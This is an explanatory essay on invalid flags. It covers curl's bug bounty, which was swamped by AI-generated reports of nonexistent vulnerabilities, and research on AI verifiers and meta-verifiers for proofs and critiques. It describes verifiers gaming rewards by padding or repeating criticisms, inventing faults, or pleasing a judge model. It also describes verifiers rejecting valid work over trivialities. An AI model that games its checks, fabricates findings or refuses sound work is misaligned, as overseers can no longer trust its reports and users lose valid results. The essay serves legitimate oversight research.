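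A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions and sorts them correctly into three groups:

- 100 look highly suspicious, and 30% of them are laundering.
- 900 look slightly odd, and 2% of them are laundering.
- 9,000 look normal, and 0.1% of them are laundering.

Filing a report costs the bank $50, so it reports a transaction if the probability of laundering times the expected fine for missing a case is more than $50. Suppose also that investigators have time for only 100 reports and choose them at random because all reports look alike.

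| Expected fine per missed case | Reports | Precision | Recall | Cases the investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 30% | 53% | 30 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 84% | about 5 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 100% | fewer than 1 |

As the fine rises, the bank misses fewer cases, but investigators also find fewer cases. The bank knows which transactions are most suspicious, but investigators can no longer tell from its reports. At the highest fine, the bank reports everything, so it has no reason to examine its transactions. Asking the bank to rate its suspicion wouldn't help if it were fined for giving a launderer a low rating, because it would rate every transaction as highly suspicious.

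Charging the bank for each report can restore some of the information. With a fine of $10,000, a charge of $250 raises the cost of a report to $300, so reporting pays only if the probability of laundering is above 3%. The bank then goes back to reporting only the 100 most suspicious transactions. Lowering the fine to $1,000 has the same effect. The right level of either depends on how many reports the investigators can handle. If they had time for 1,000, they would find 48 cases under the $10,000 fine without the charge, but only 30 with it.

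Takáts considers the empirical evidence consistent with his model, but a later study gives a more mixed picture. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used detailed data from the Italian authorities to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

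This is evidence that pressure on banks produces some useful reports. It is consistent with the model, which predicts trouble only when fines are excessive. In the example above, a bank that faces no fine files no reports, and a bank that faces a fine of $1,000 files only the most useful ones. The Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections. The number of good reports can also rise while their share of all reports falls, and the share matters to an agency that can read only some of them.

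### A bounty that paid only for real bugs

Invalid reports overwhelmed the bug bounty programme of curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers, even though such reports earned nothing. In a bug bounty, a software project offers money to anyone who reports a security vulnerability, but pays only after its own developers have confirmed it.

curl's bug-bounty programme began in April 2019 and at first worked well. By the time it ended, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. The trouble came when people used language models to write reports about problems that did not exist, which Stenberg and others call "AI slop". In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that slop made up about 20% of that year's submissions. Only about 5% of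 submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, a much lower share than in earlier years.

People kept sending invalid reports because they lost almost nothing when one was rejected. The average award was about $1,150, so a report that takes a dollar's worth of effort is profitable on average if its chance of success is better than 1 in 1,150. Writing a convincing report used to take time and some expertise, which kept out most people who hadn't found anything. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the bounty's original purpose as paying people to spend time and energy finding flaws. Language models made it possible to claim the payment without that work.

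The maintainers had to judge the reports. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes a security team of seven experienced developers who then received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report usually involved several of them and could take from hours to several days. If each invalid report took three person-hours and 5% of reports were valid, the team would spend 57 person-hours on invalid reports for every genuine vulnerability.

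Better writing made the problem worse because convincing evidence has to be tested before anyone can dismiss it. One report in Stenberg's 2026 slides named a function that did not exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that did not happen. Stenberg had already warned in January 2024 that better-looking reports take longer to investigate and discard, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026).

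LWN describes several ways Stenberg tried to discourage such reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed some of them publicly, which helped somewhat but not enough. None of these measures imposed a dependable penalty. A banned reporter, for example, loses only the old account, which is worth very little if a new one is free. A deposit that the project kept when a report was invalid would be harder to avoid, but it might also put off honest researchers who weren't sure of their findings.

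In January 2026, the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. The project ended the bounty at the end of the month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the reason given in the new policy, which was "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

The invented reports almost disappeared, though probably not because curl ended the bounty. Two weeks after it ended, Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of February 12, 2026 that submissions had fallen but slop was still arriving. By spring the slop was almost gone. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better AI tools and points out that many other projects saw the same improvement, including some that didn't use HackerOne, the platform through which curl receives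 reports. Ending the bounty may have helped, but the curl figures can't separate its effect from that of the tools.

The number of reports then rose, even without payment. In May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that they were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, or more than one a day, and that their quality was higher than ever. Money was evidently not the only reason to submit them. Security.NL's *Curl accepteert een maand lang geen meldingen van beveiligingslekken* reported that the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports, even valid ones, from July 1 to August 3 so that its developers could rest.

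Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October, every recent report had involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. The main difficulty was now the number of good reports. Many of them also presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, which adds work because a vulnerability starts a formal disclosure process. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains of reports that combine options in ways no real user would, and says researchers almost never understate the severity of what they find. Since October 26, the project has asked people to submit less serious vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it.

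Figures from November show how much the measured validity of a flag depends on what it claims. At the project's request, Anthropic had scanned curl's code with its OSS-Scanner service, which reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the developers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

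Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something wrong with the code, a precision of 91%. But all 45 claimed a vulnerability, and only five of those claims were valid, a precision of 11%. The second figure is low partly because the project had recently raised its requirements for calling a minor problem a vulnerability. No bounty was offered, so payment for confirmed vulnerabilities can't explain the overstatement.

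The change proposed in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Even the valid reports took considerable work, because they were long and their suggested fixes often needed replacing. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He welcomed the help in finding them, but said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

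## How often do AI verifiers give the right verdict without finding the real mismatch?

Finding out how often AI verifiers are right for the wrong reason requires reading their criticisms one by one, just as the curl developers had to read all 45 reports to count the valid ones. Two research groups have done this by comparing models' criticisms with criticisms people had written about the same material.

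Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a collection of paired answers in which people chose the better answer and explained why. They gave models the same task, and when a model chose correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's criticism with the human one. By this measure, the criticism was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct choices, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those made by RM-R1, a small model trained specifically to judge answers. Wang and colleagues summarise the problem as affecting 20 to 30% of correct choices, but the rates for two of these three models are above that range.

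A flawed criticism in this sense isn't always an invalid flag. Some were false, while others were true but trivial and missed the main problem. A model could also identify a real fault that the human annotator hadn't mentioned, and the comparison would count that criticism as flawed.

The comparison is also sometimes wrong. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 criticisms by hand and tried several ways of scoring them automatically. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared only the main points of the two criticisms, it agreed with the hand labels on 45 of the 49. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, a measured rate of 26% would correspond to a true rate of about 21%, though this correction is rough because it rests on only 49 examples.

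### Why a choice between two answers hides bad reasons

A model that can't tell which of two answers is better will still choose correctly half the time. Suppose a model either knows which answer is better or guesses at random. On average, it will guess right as often as it guesses wrong, so if its accuracy is A, lucky guesses make up (1 − A)/A of its correct choices. The table compares this fraction, calculated from each model's accuracy on HelpSteer3, with what Wang and colleagues measured.

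| Model | Accuracy | Correct choices with a flawed criticism | Correct choices that coin flips would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 24% |
| RM-R1 | 65% | 44% | 54% |

Luck could therefore explain much of the problem, though the models don't choose purely at random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has more flawed criticisms than luck alone would produce. It may have relied on a feature common in better answers, such as clearer structure, or its criticisms may have differed from the annotators'. RM-R1 has fewer than luck would produce, perhaps because some of its wrong choices were consistent errors rather than unlucky guesses, and so weren't matched by lucky correct choices.

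Guessing a numerical answer is much harder. If a model could solve 65% of a set of maths problems and had a 1% chance of guessing each of the others, only about 0.5% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the maths problems in MATH-500 and found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model they tested.

Developers who train models on maths often remove true-or-false questions for this reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. They can't rewrite a verifier's verdict this way, because it is always a true-or-false answer. They can only ask the verifier for something more, such as the location of the error, and score that as well.

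### Right and wrong reasons for rejecting a proof

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematical proofs in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They collected 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof and marked the first fatal error (one that breaks the argument) and any smaller errors before it. The verifiers received the problem and the proof, and had to list the errors they found.

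Each verifier received two sets of scores. One counted only whether it accepted or rejected the proof correctly. For the other, a language model compared the verifier's report with the experts' notes and gave credit as follows:

- 1 for a correct acceptance, or for a rejection that names all the errors that matter.
- 0.75 for a rejection that finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few false ones.
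- 0.5 for a correct rejection with a poor or wrong reason.
- 0 for a wrong verdict.

The language model's scores agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time, much better than most models do when they judge a criticism without expert notes.

Here are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting (GPT-5.5-xhigh) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The last column is the second score for invalid proofs divided by the first.

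| | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 73.3% | 37.9% |
| Score on invalid proofs when reasons count | 55.1 | 35.0 |
| Average credit per correct rejection | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, it had usually found the right error. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected almost twice as many, but its reasons matched the experts' less well. The other verifiers scored between 0.73 and 0.83 per correct rejection, so Claude Opus 4.8 was unusual in how often its rejections identified the right error.

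When reasons counted, the average score of the 11 verifiers on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points, from 57.5 to 45.2. A correct rejection with a poor reason still gets half credit, so if all the lost credit came from such rejections, they would make up about 25% of the invalid proofs, or 43% of the correct rejections. The true figure is lower if reports that found the fatal error but missed something smaller lost some of that credit. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about half of correct rejections for GPT-5.5-xhigh and about 15% for Claude Opus 4.8.

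These rates come from proofs that are unusually hard to judge. Kong and colleagues had the model Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. Verifiers would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

Rejecting valid proofs becomes a bigger problem when most proofs are valid. If only 5% of proofs were invalid and both models kept the rates in the table, only 15% of the proofs GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected would be invalid, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. The share of rejections that also identified the right error would be even lower for both models.

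### Rejected for trivialities

Kong and colleagues classified why two verifiers gave wrong verdicts. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It objected when proofs skipped steps that mathematicians normally leave out, and it objected to equivalent phrasings and harmless choices of notation. In a typical example, a verifier rejects a sound argument about stability for using a standard approximation without deriving it.

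Some of this strictness may come from the prompt. Every verifier had instructions to accept a claim only if the proof adequately justified it, and to judge conservatively when a step was plausible but under-justified. But Intern-S2-Preview-35B had the same prompt and rejected only 17 valid proofs. It also accepted 251 invalid proofs, while GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112.

The benchmark also counts a proof as valid only if the experts recorded no errors, and the errors they recorded include notation slips and small missing justifications that an author could easily fix. To score well, a verifier therefore has to reject proofs with small gaps that the experts recorded and accept proofs with small gaps that they considered normal. Mathematicians might well disagree about some of these cases.

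The errors that the verifiers missed were often more serious. Unjustified leaps of logic were the largest group of errors missed by both models, and accounted for 51 of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted. A verifier can therefore be too strict about routine steps and too lenient about important ones, and changing its overall strictness would fix one problem but worsen the other.

### What happened when training rewarded the criticism

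These comparisons of finished models don't show where bad reasons come from. Wang and colleagues also trained verifiers, so they could change the reward and observe the effect. Rewarding recall led the verifiers to produce a large number of criticisms, and rewarding F1 led them to repeat criticisms.

Repetition can raise an F1 score without telling the reader anything new. Suppose the human criticism makes two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model then repeats the matching point four times, and the scorer counts each copy, precision rises to 5/8 and F1 to 0.56. In the actual runs, the responses became very long, and the reward for criticisms rose while the reward for correct choices fell.

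The reward that Wang and colleagues settled on combines the choice and the criticism:

- −1 if the output is not in the required format.
- 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer.
- 1 if it chooses the right answer with a criticism that doesn't match the human one.
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer and the F1 similarity between the main points of the two criticisms is above 0.5. The weight λ is between 0 and 1.

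Suppose a model writes eight attempts at one pair. All eight choose the right answer, but only two give a matching criticism. A reward for the choice alone gives every attempt the same score, so the group provides no training signal. With λ = 1, the two attempts with matching criticisms score 2 and the other six score 1. The average is 1.25, so the update favours those two.

But training with the combined reward can still reinforce lucky guesses. If four of the eight attempts choose wrongly and the other four guess correctly but give worthless criticisms, the correct guesses still score 1 against an average of 0.5. This is most likely to happen on hard pairs, where the model has the most to learn.

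Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding good criticisms when the choice was wrong. This made the verifier slightly less accurate, and its reward stagnated or declined late in training. They had found that wrong choices almost always came with bad criticisms, so the reward in those cases may mostly have gone to criticisms that the scorer mistakenly rated as good.

### How much the new reward helped

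The gain in accuracy was modest. On seven benchmarks, the smaller of their two verifiers averaged 63.4% with the criticism reward and 61.6% when they removed it and kept everything else the same. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists don't add up to that.)

The difference was larger in a test where the verifier chose the best of several computer programs written by another model. A single program, without any selection, passed the tests 77.1% of the time. With eight to choose from, the verifier trained on criticisms picked a working program 86.0% of the time. The one trained only on choices did so 75.0% of the time, which was worse than no selection. Its picks also got slightly worse as the number of candidates rose from two to eight, which suggests that it was responding to some feature that had little to do with whether the program worked. On maths problems,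 the gap between the two verifiers was less than two points.

Another test had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite answers, with instructions to change only what the verifiers' criticisms mentioned. The rewritten programs passed 87.2% of the time with criticisms from the verifier that had learned from human criticisms, and 82.3% with criticisms from the other verifier. The same process selected the starting answers in both cases, so the difference is more likely to reflect the quality of the criticisms.

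Wang and colleagues also counted the different adjectives and verbs in the verifiers' criticisms. Their verifier used 4,436, while the one trained on choices alone used only 1,633. The verifier trained on choices alone also used words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, which could describe almost any good answer. This fits the idea that a model rewarded for its choices can earn the reward while using stock phrases, although a large vocabulary doesn't make a criticism valid.

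### A learned substitute for human criticism

Human criticisms are expensive, and Wang and colleagues had them for only 22% of their training pairs. Asking a language model whether each criticism is correct would be cheaper. They tested this on the 49 hand-labelled examples, without showing the model what the human annotator had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 36 correctly, GPT-5 mini judged 24 correctly, and GPT-4o mini judged 13 correctly, which is worse than guessing.

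Instead, they trained a second model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward. It sees the request, both answers and the verifier's criticism, but not the human criticism. It learns from the pairs that have a human criticism and then scores the rest. This resembles an audit of 22% of the flags, except that they use the results to estimate the quality of the other flags instead of rewarding those unchecked.

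MetaRM has to keep learning while the verifier trains. At each step, Wang and colleagues first updated it on the verifier's latest criticisms of pairs with human feedback, then used it to score the remaining pairs. A frozen version was about as accurate at first but got steadily worse, because the verifier's criticisms grew less like the ones it had learned from. On HelpSteer3, training with the updated version and human criticisms for only half of the data worked about as well as training with human criticisms for all of it.

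They also tried leaving out the substitute, so that they rewarded both choices and criticisms on half of the pairs and only choices on the other half. This did worse than rewarding only choices on every pair, which they attribute to conflicting signals. A developer with a few human criticisms therefore can't assume that adding them to an existing reward will improve results.

MetaRM also could not safely replace the reward for correct choices, because a known correct choice limits the damage when the learned score is wrong. When Wang and colleagues used MetaRM's score alone on the pairs without human criticism, one verifier improved slightly, but another fell from 52% to 36% on one benchmark.

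### Two papers that report no gaming

A developer can train a critic without the critic gaming its reward. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to solve maths problems and, after each step, write a short criticism and mark the step as correct or incorrect. The reward for criticism depends only on whether the last mark matches the correctness of the final answer. This reward updates only the text of the criticisms, not the solution.

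Xu and colleagues looked for reward hacking and report no evidence of it. They note that the model didn't come to approve or reject everything. It marked 21% of final answers as wrong, when 29% were wrong. It also marked 23% of steps as wrong, compared with about 19% according to their judge, GPT-5 mini.

These totals are weak evidence, because a model that marked 23% of steps at random would produce the same figure. The paper's other results are stronger evidence. A version trained without the criticism reward flagged 32% of the wrong steps and 6% of the sound ones, while the version trained with it flagged 57% and 15%. Adding random flags to the first version's until 15% of sound steps were flagged would have caught only about 38% of the wrong ones. The reward therefore taught the model something about which steps were wrong, although each version was marking its own solutions, so the comparison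 isn't exact.

Many of the flags were still invalid. By GPT-5 mini's labels, only 49% of the steps the model flagged were wrong, down from 57% without the criticism reward. The true figure may be lower. On one set of competition problems, Xu and colleagues had the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 judge the steps too, and it considered only 10% of them wrong, compared with GPT-5 mini's 19%. By Opus's labels, the share of flagged steps on that set that were wrong falls from 48% to about 27%. The paper's main measure hardly changes, because it gives equal weight to the model's performance on sound and wrong steps, regardless of how many there are of each.

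In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained a code-writing model alongside a critic that reviews its code. They ran each program against a set of tests and used the results to train the critic to predict whether the program would pass, score passing programs higher than failing ones, and name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a missing import.

The critic's scores also affected the coder's training, but only to the extent that they agreed with the tests. For each group of attempts at the same problem, Cao and He multiplied the critic's score by the correlation between the critic's ranking and the test results, then added it to the usual reward signal. A critic that ranked the programs no better than chance therefore had no influence. Without this weighting, the coder's average pass rate fell from 48.3% to 46.0%, close to the 45.2% it reached when the critic's scores were not used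 in its training.

Cao and He report no reward hacking and suggest that the link to test results prevented it. They mention this only briefly while discussing limitations, so it is weaker evidence than a dedicated test would be. Their critic also had little to gain from tricks, because it learned to predict known outcomes and wasn't rewarded for persuading a judge.

In both papers, the training signal came from something the critic's wording couldn't change, either a known final answer or the result of running a program. Wang and colleagues' scorer read the criticism itself, so the model could raise its reward by writing differently. But the rewards in those two papers check less of the critic's stated reason. Xu and colleagues' reward ignores what the criticism says. Cao and He's critic has to name the type of failure, but "wrong output" would be the correct type for the faulty progression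 function, and it wouldn't help a programmer find the (n − 2).

### Inability, strictness or a learned shortcut?

A verifier can raise an invalid flag because it tried and failed to follow the work, because it overstated the seriousness of a real issue, or because training rewarded such flags. A better model might fix the first problem, and clearer standards might fix the second, but the third calls for a different reward.

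Kong and colleagues recorded why verifiers rejected valid proofs, so their results are most useful for separating inability from strictness. On 31 problems that the verifiers also had to solve, the models that wrote better proofs rejected more of the invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Lack of ability is therefore a plausible reason for missing errors, but a poor explanation for rejecting valid proofs, which the better provers tended to do more often. On those problems, GPT-5.5-xhigh wrote the largest number of correct proofs but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs.

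More reasoning effort didn't help much either. GPT-5.5 had almost the same rates of correct acceptance and rejection at its highest reasoning setting as at the next one down, although its reasons were slightly better. Its main problem seems to be its standards.

However, strict standards can themselves be a learned shortcut. A verifier trained mostly on faulty work gets more reward by rejecting when in doubt, and it may learn to treat any small omission as enough reason to reject. Neither Kong and colleagues' benchmark nor Wang and colleagues' figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can rule this out, since both come from testing models only after training.

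The best evidence for a shortcut comes from Wang and colleagues' training runs. When they changed the reward but kept the model and data the same, the criticisms changed. Under the recall reward, making more criticisms raised the model's reward but worsened its benchmark results. Inability alone can't explain this. Xu and colleagues' comparison is evidence against a shortcut, because their reward made the model much better at finding wrong steps, although it also made the model flag more sound ones.

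None of these experiments shows directly whether a verifier did the check. A model can work through a proof carefully and still describe the error badly, or skip most of the work and name a common error that happens to be there. Comparing its report with an expert's catches many bad reasons, but a lucky guess that names the right error still gets full credit.

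## Can a second model judge whether a flagged mismatch exists?

An expert's notes make it much easier to tell whether a verifier has named the right fault, but experts can't annotate every proof that a model grades during training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to replace most of that work with a second model, called a meta-verifier. It reads a proof and the verifier's report on it, then judges whether the reported faults exist. Shao and colleagues built the meta-verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes and grades proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

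### Full marks for an invented fault

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The verifier had to list the faults it found and give its own score. A correctly formatted report earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was the verifier's score and s was the mathematician's.

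The list of faults had no effect on this reward. Suppose the task is to prove that if n² is even, then n is even, and a model submits this: "Let n be even, so n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², which is even." Every line is true, but the argument proves the converse, so an expert gives it 0. A verifier that also gives it 0 earns the full reward of 1, whether it reports this error or claims that "4k² is odd when k is odd", which is false because 4k² is always even.

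### Adding a rating for the reasons

To train the meta-verifier, mathematicians also rated a set of the verifier's reports. A report got 0 if all the faults it named were unfounded, 0.5 if only some were, and 1 if all were real. A report whose faults were all real still got only 0.5 if it was badly worded or its score didn't fit its findings. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. Its reward had the same form as the verifier's and was higher for closer predictions.

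Shao and colleagues then trained the verifier further and multiplied its old reward by the meta-verifier's rating. With a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes, four possible reports on the proof about even numbers would earn the following:

| Fault reported | Verifier's score | Reward for the score | Rating of the report | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It proves the converse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
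| 4k² is odd when k is odd | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The report in the last row misses the error but still gets a perfect rating. The meta-verifier's instructions require this, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Otherwise the meta-verifier would have to search each proof for missed faults, which is the verifier's job. A missed fault lowers the verifier's reward only through the expert's score.

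When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that submits a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it identifies the real faults and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. For a proof that scores 0.5, an accurate self-assessment brings the reward to 0.62, and a claim of perfection brings it to 0.50.

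### What the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 measures

After the change, the average rating of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1. The verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied part of the reward. The average rating would also have risen if the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier wrongly accepted. Ratings by mathematicians who took no part in the training would be better evidence.

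The starting figure of 0.85 was also high, partly because reports that name no faults normally get a 1. If half of the reports named no faults, the other half averaged 0.70 before the change and 0.92 after it. The verifier could also have raised its average by reporting fewer faults, but this is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because its scores stayed as accurate as before. If it had only reported fewer faults, it would have scored more flawed proofs wrongly.

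### Does rewarding reasons improve verdicts?

Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B to grade university-level proofs, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward that also depended on the model's reasons. They tested both versions on 94 proofs not used in training.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
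| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |

The second reward did better on both measures, but the difference is small for a test of this size. If between half and two-thirds of the 94 proofs were invalid, a gap of 4.8 percentage points amounts to two or three proofs. With 60 invalid proofs, each rejection rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both verifiers graded the same proofs, but it can't rule out that rewarding reasons made no difference. The test also scored only the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the reasons improved.

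The model that judged the reasons had an easier job than DeepSeek's meta-verifier, because it could see the expert's notes on each proof.

The two rewards also treat a wrong reason differently. Kong and colleagues gave half credit for rejecting an invalid proof for a wrong reason, while DeepSeek's product gives nothing if the meta-verifier recognises every named fault as unfounded. To see how this affects a verifier that guesses, suppose that 80% of the training proofs have a fatal error and the rest are sound. An honest search finds the error half of the time and never raises a false alarm, while a guessed fault turns out to be real one time in ten. The average rewards are:

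| What the reward measures | Search honestly | Reject with a guessed fault | Accept unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Verdict, with half credit for a wrong reason | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Verdict times the rating of the reasons | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Both rewards for reasons make honest searching the best choice here. On harder proofs, where a search finds the error only one time in five, honest searching earns 0.36. Guessing then earns a higher reward under the half-credit rule but not under the product.

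This advantage depends on the meta-verifier being right. If it accepted half of the invented faults, a guess would earn 0.44 under the product as well. The product also rewards accepting a proof without reading it more than guessing a fault, which could make a verifier that can't find the error more likely to report no fault.

### Labelling proofs without people

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

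1. The verifier writes n independent reports on a proof.
2. For each report that names a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The report counts as confirmed if a majority of them support it.
3. The procedure looks at the reports that gave the proof its lowest score. If at least k of them are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a label of 1.
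5. In any other case, the procedure discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

With n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, three of the eight reports on a sound proof might invent a fatal error. If each assessment is right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, a majority of five confirms each invented error about 6% of the time. The proof gets the correct label 84% of the time and the wrong one 1% of the time. In the remaining 15% of cases, exactly one report is confirmed, and the proof is discarded or sent to a mathematician.

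The procedure protects much less against errors that reports rarely find. If each report has a 30% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof, all eight miss it 6% of the time. If the chance is only 2%, all eight miss it 85% of the time, and even 64 reports all miss it 27% of the time. When every report misses the error, the meta-verifier can't help, because there is no valid flag to confirm. It may even make a correct verdict wrong. If a report rejects a flawed proof because of an invented fault, the meta-verifier rejects the fault, and the proof may then get a label of 1. The next round of training then rewards the verifier for accepting that proof.

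These calculations also assume that errors in the reports are independent, which seems optimistic for repeated runs of one model. Kong and colleagues ran their final verifier eight times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. A single run accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If the runs had failed independently, only about 19% of valid proofs would have passed all eight, but 79.4% did. The runs therefore mostly agreed, including when they were wrong, and 15% of invalid proofs also passed all eight. More runs of the same verifier would probably not have caught most of those.

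The automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely in DeepSeek's last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement with expert judgments, but they give no rate. Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Undetected errors in the labels therefore can't have ruined the training, but these results depend on the whole system and don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

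### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A meta-verifier can also be wrong, and so can a third model added to check it, as in Strulovici's chain of monitors. DeepSeek's chain is short, though, because its meta-verifier learned from mathematicians' ratings.

But the meta-verifier's training repeated the weakness it was supposed to correct. It has to explain what is wrong with a report before rating it, but its reward depends only on the rating, so it could learn to predict ratings from a report's tone or length. Learning which ratings are most common may be even easier. If the mathematicians' ratings averaged 0.85, a meta-verifier that gave every report a 1 would earn an average reward of 0.85 without reading any of them.

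Shao and colleagues also trained DeepSeek's improved verifier on the meta-verifier's task, so one model both grades proofs and assesses the reports on them. If that model marks a correct step as wrong when it grades a proof, it may well make the same mistake when it assesses the report.

The usual reply to the regress is that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues say this, and also that language models need fewer examples to learn to confirm faults than to find them, but they don't give figures for either claim. Confirming is plainly easier when the fault is a proof step stating that 4k² is odd when k is odd, because anyone can test that step with one line of algebra, without reading the rest of the proof.

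This is less clearly true when the fault is an omission. One proof in Kong and colleagues' collection is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves with a given area. It shows that only a circle can be the minimum, then concludes that the circle is the minimum without proving that a minimum exists. To confirm this fault, a judge has to read the whole proof to make sure that no other step supplies the missing argument. The judge also has to determine that the omission is fatal, and not a detail that mathematicians normally leave out.

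Outside mathematics, confirmation may well be harder still, because faults in an essay are usually less definite than faults in a proof.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested weak judges on programming problems and visual puzzles, with and without a critic that argued about the proposed answer. The critic made the judge's verdicts substantially better in three of five combinations of models and tasks, and no better in the other two. It helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its criticism as a claim to verify. A judge that only summarised the criticism gained nothing from it. By the same reasoning, a meta-verifier has to do some checking of its own, even if it has less to check than the verifier.

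### Pointing at the fault

A program can check some flags without a second model by comparing the location of the reported fault with a known answer. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained verifiers to decide whether an image matches a written description. When a verifier judged that an image didn't match, it had to either explain why in words or draw a box around the part that was wrong.

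A small language model judged the written reasons by comparing them with a reference explanation. A program scored the boxes by dividing the area shared by the verifier's box and the correct box by the total area the two covered. If both boxes are the same size and overlap by half, the score is one-third. A verifier therefore gets little reward for drawing a box around the entire image when the fault is small.

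Zhang and colleagues say that boxes outperform written reasons, but the two were almost equally accurate on their main benchmark. One model scored 66.1% with boxes and 66.2% with written reasons, and another scored 67.1% and 67.0%. The clear advantage of boxes was speed. Scoring a box took about a thousandth of the time that the language model needed to score a written reason, and each training step was about 20% shorter. Boxes were also scored without a judge model, so the verifier could not raise its reward by writing a persuasive explanation.

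A verifier can still game this reward. A box shows where the fault is but not what it is, so a verifier can earn full credit by marking a cup of the wrong colour while believing the cup is the wrong size. It can also guess that the fault lies in the most prominent object. The reward also requires someone to draw the correct boxes first.

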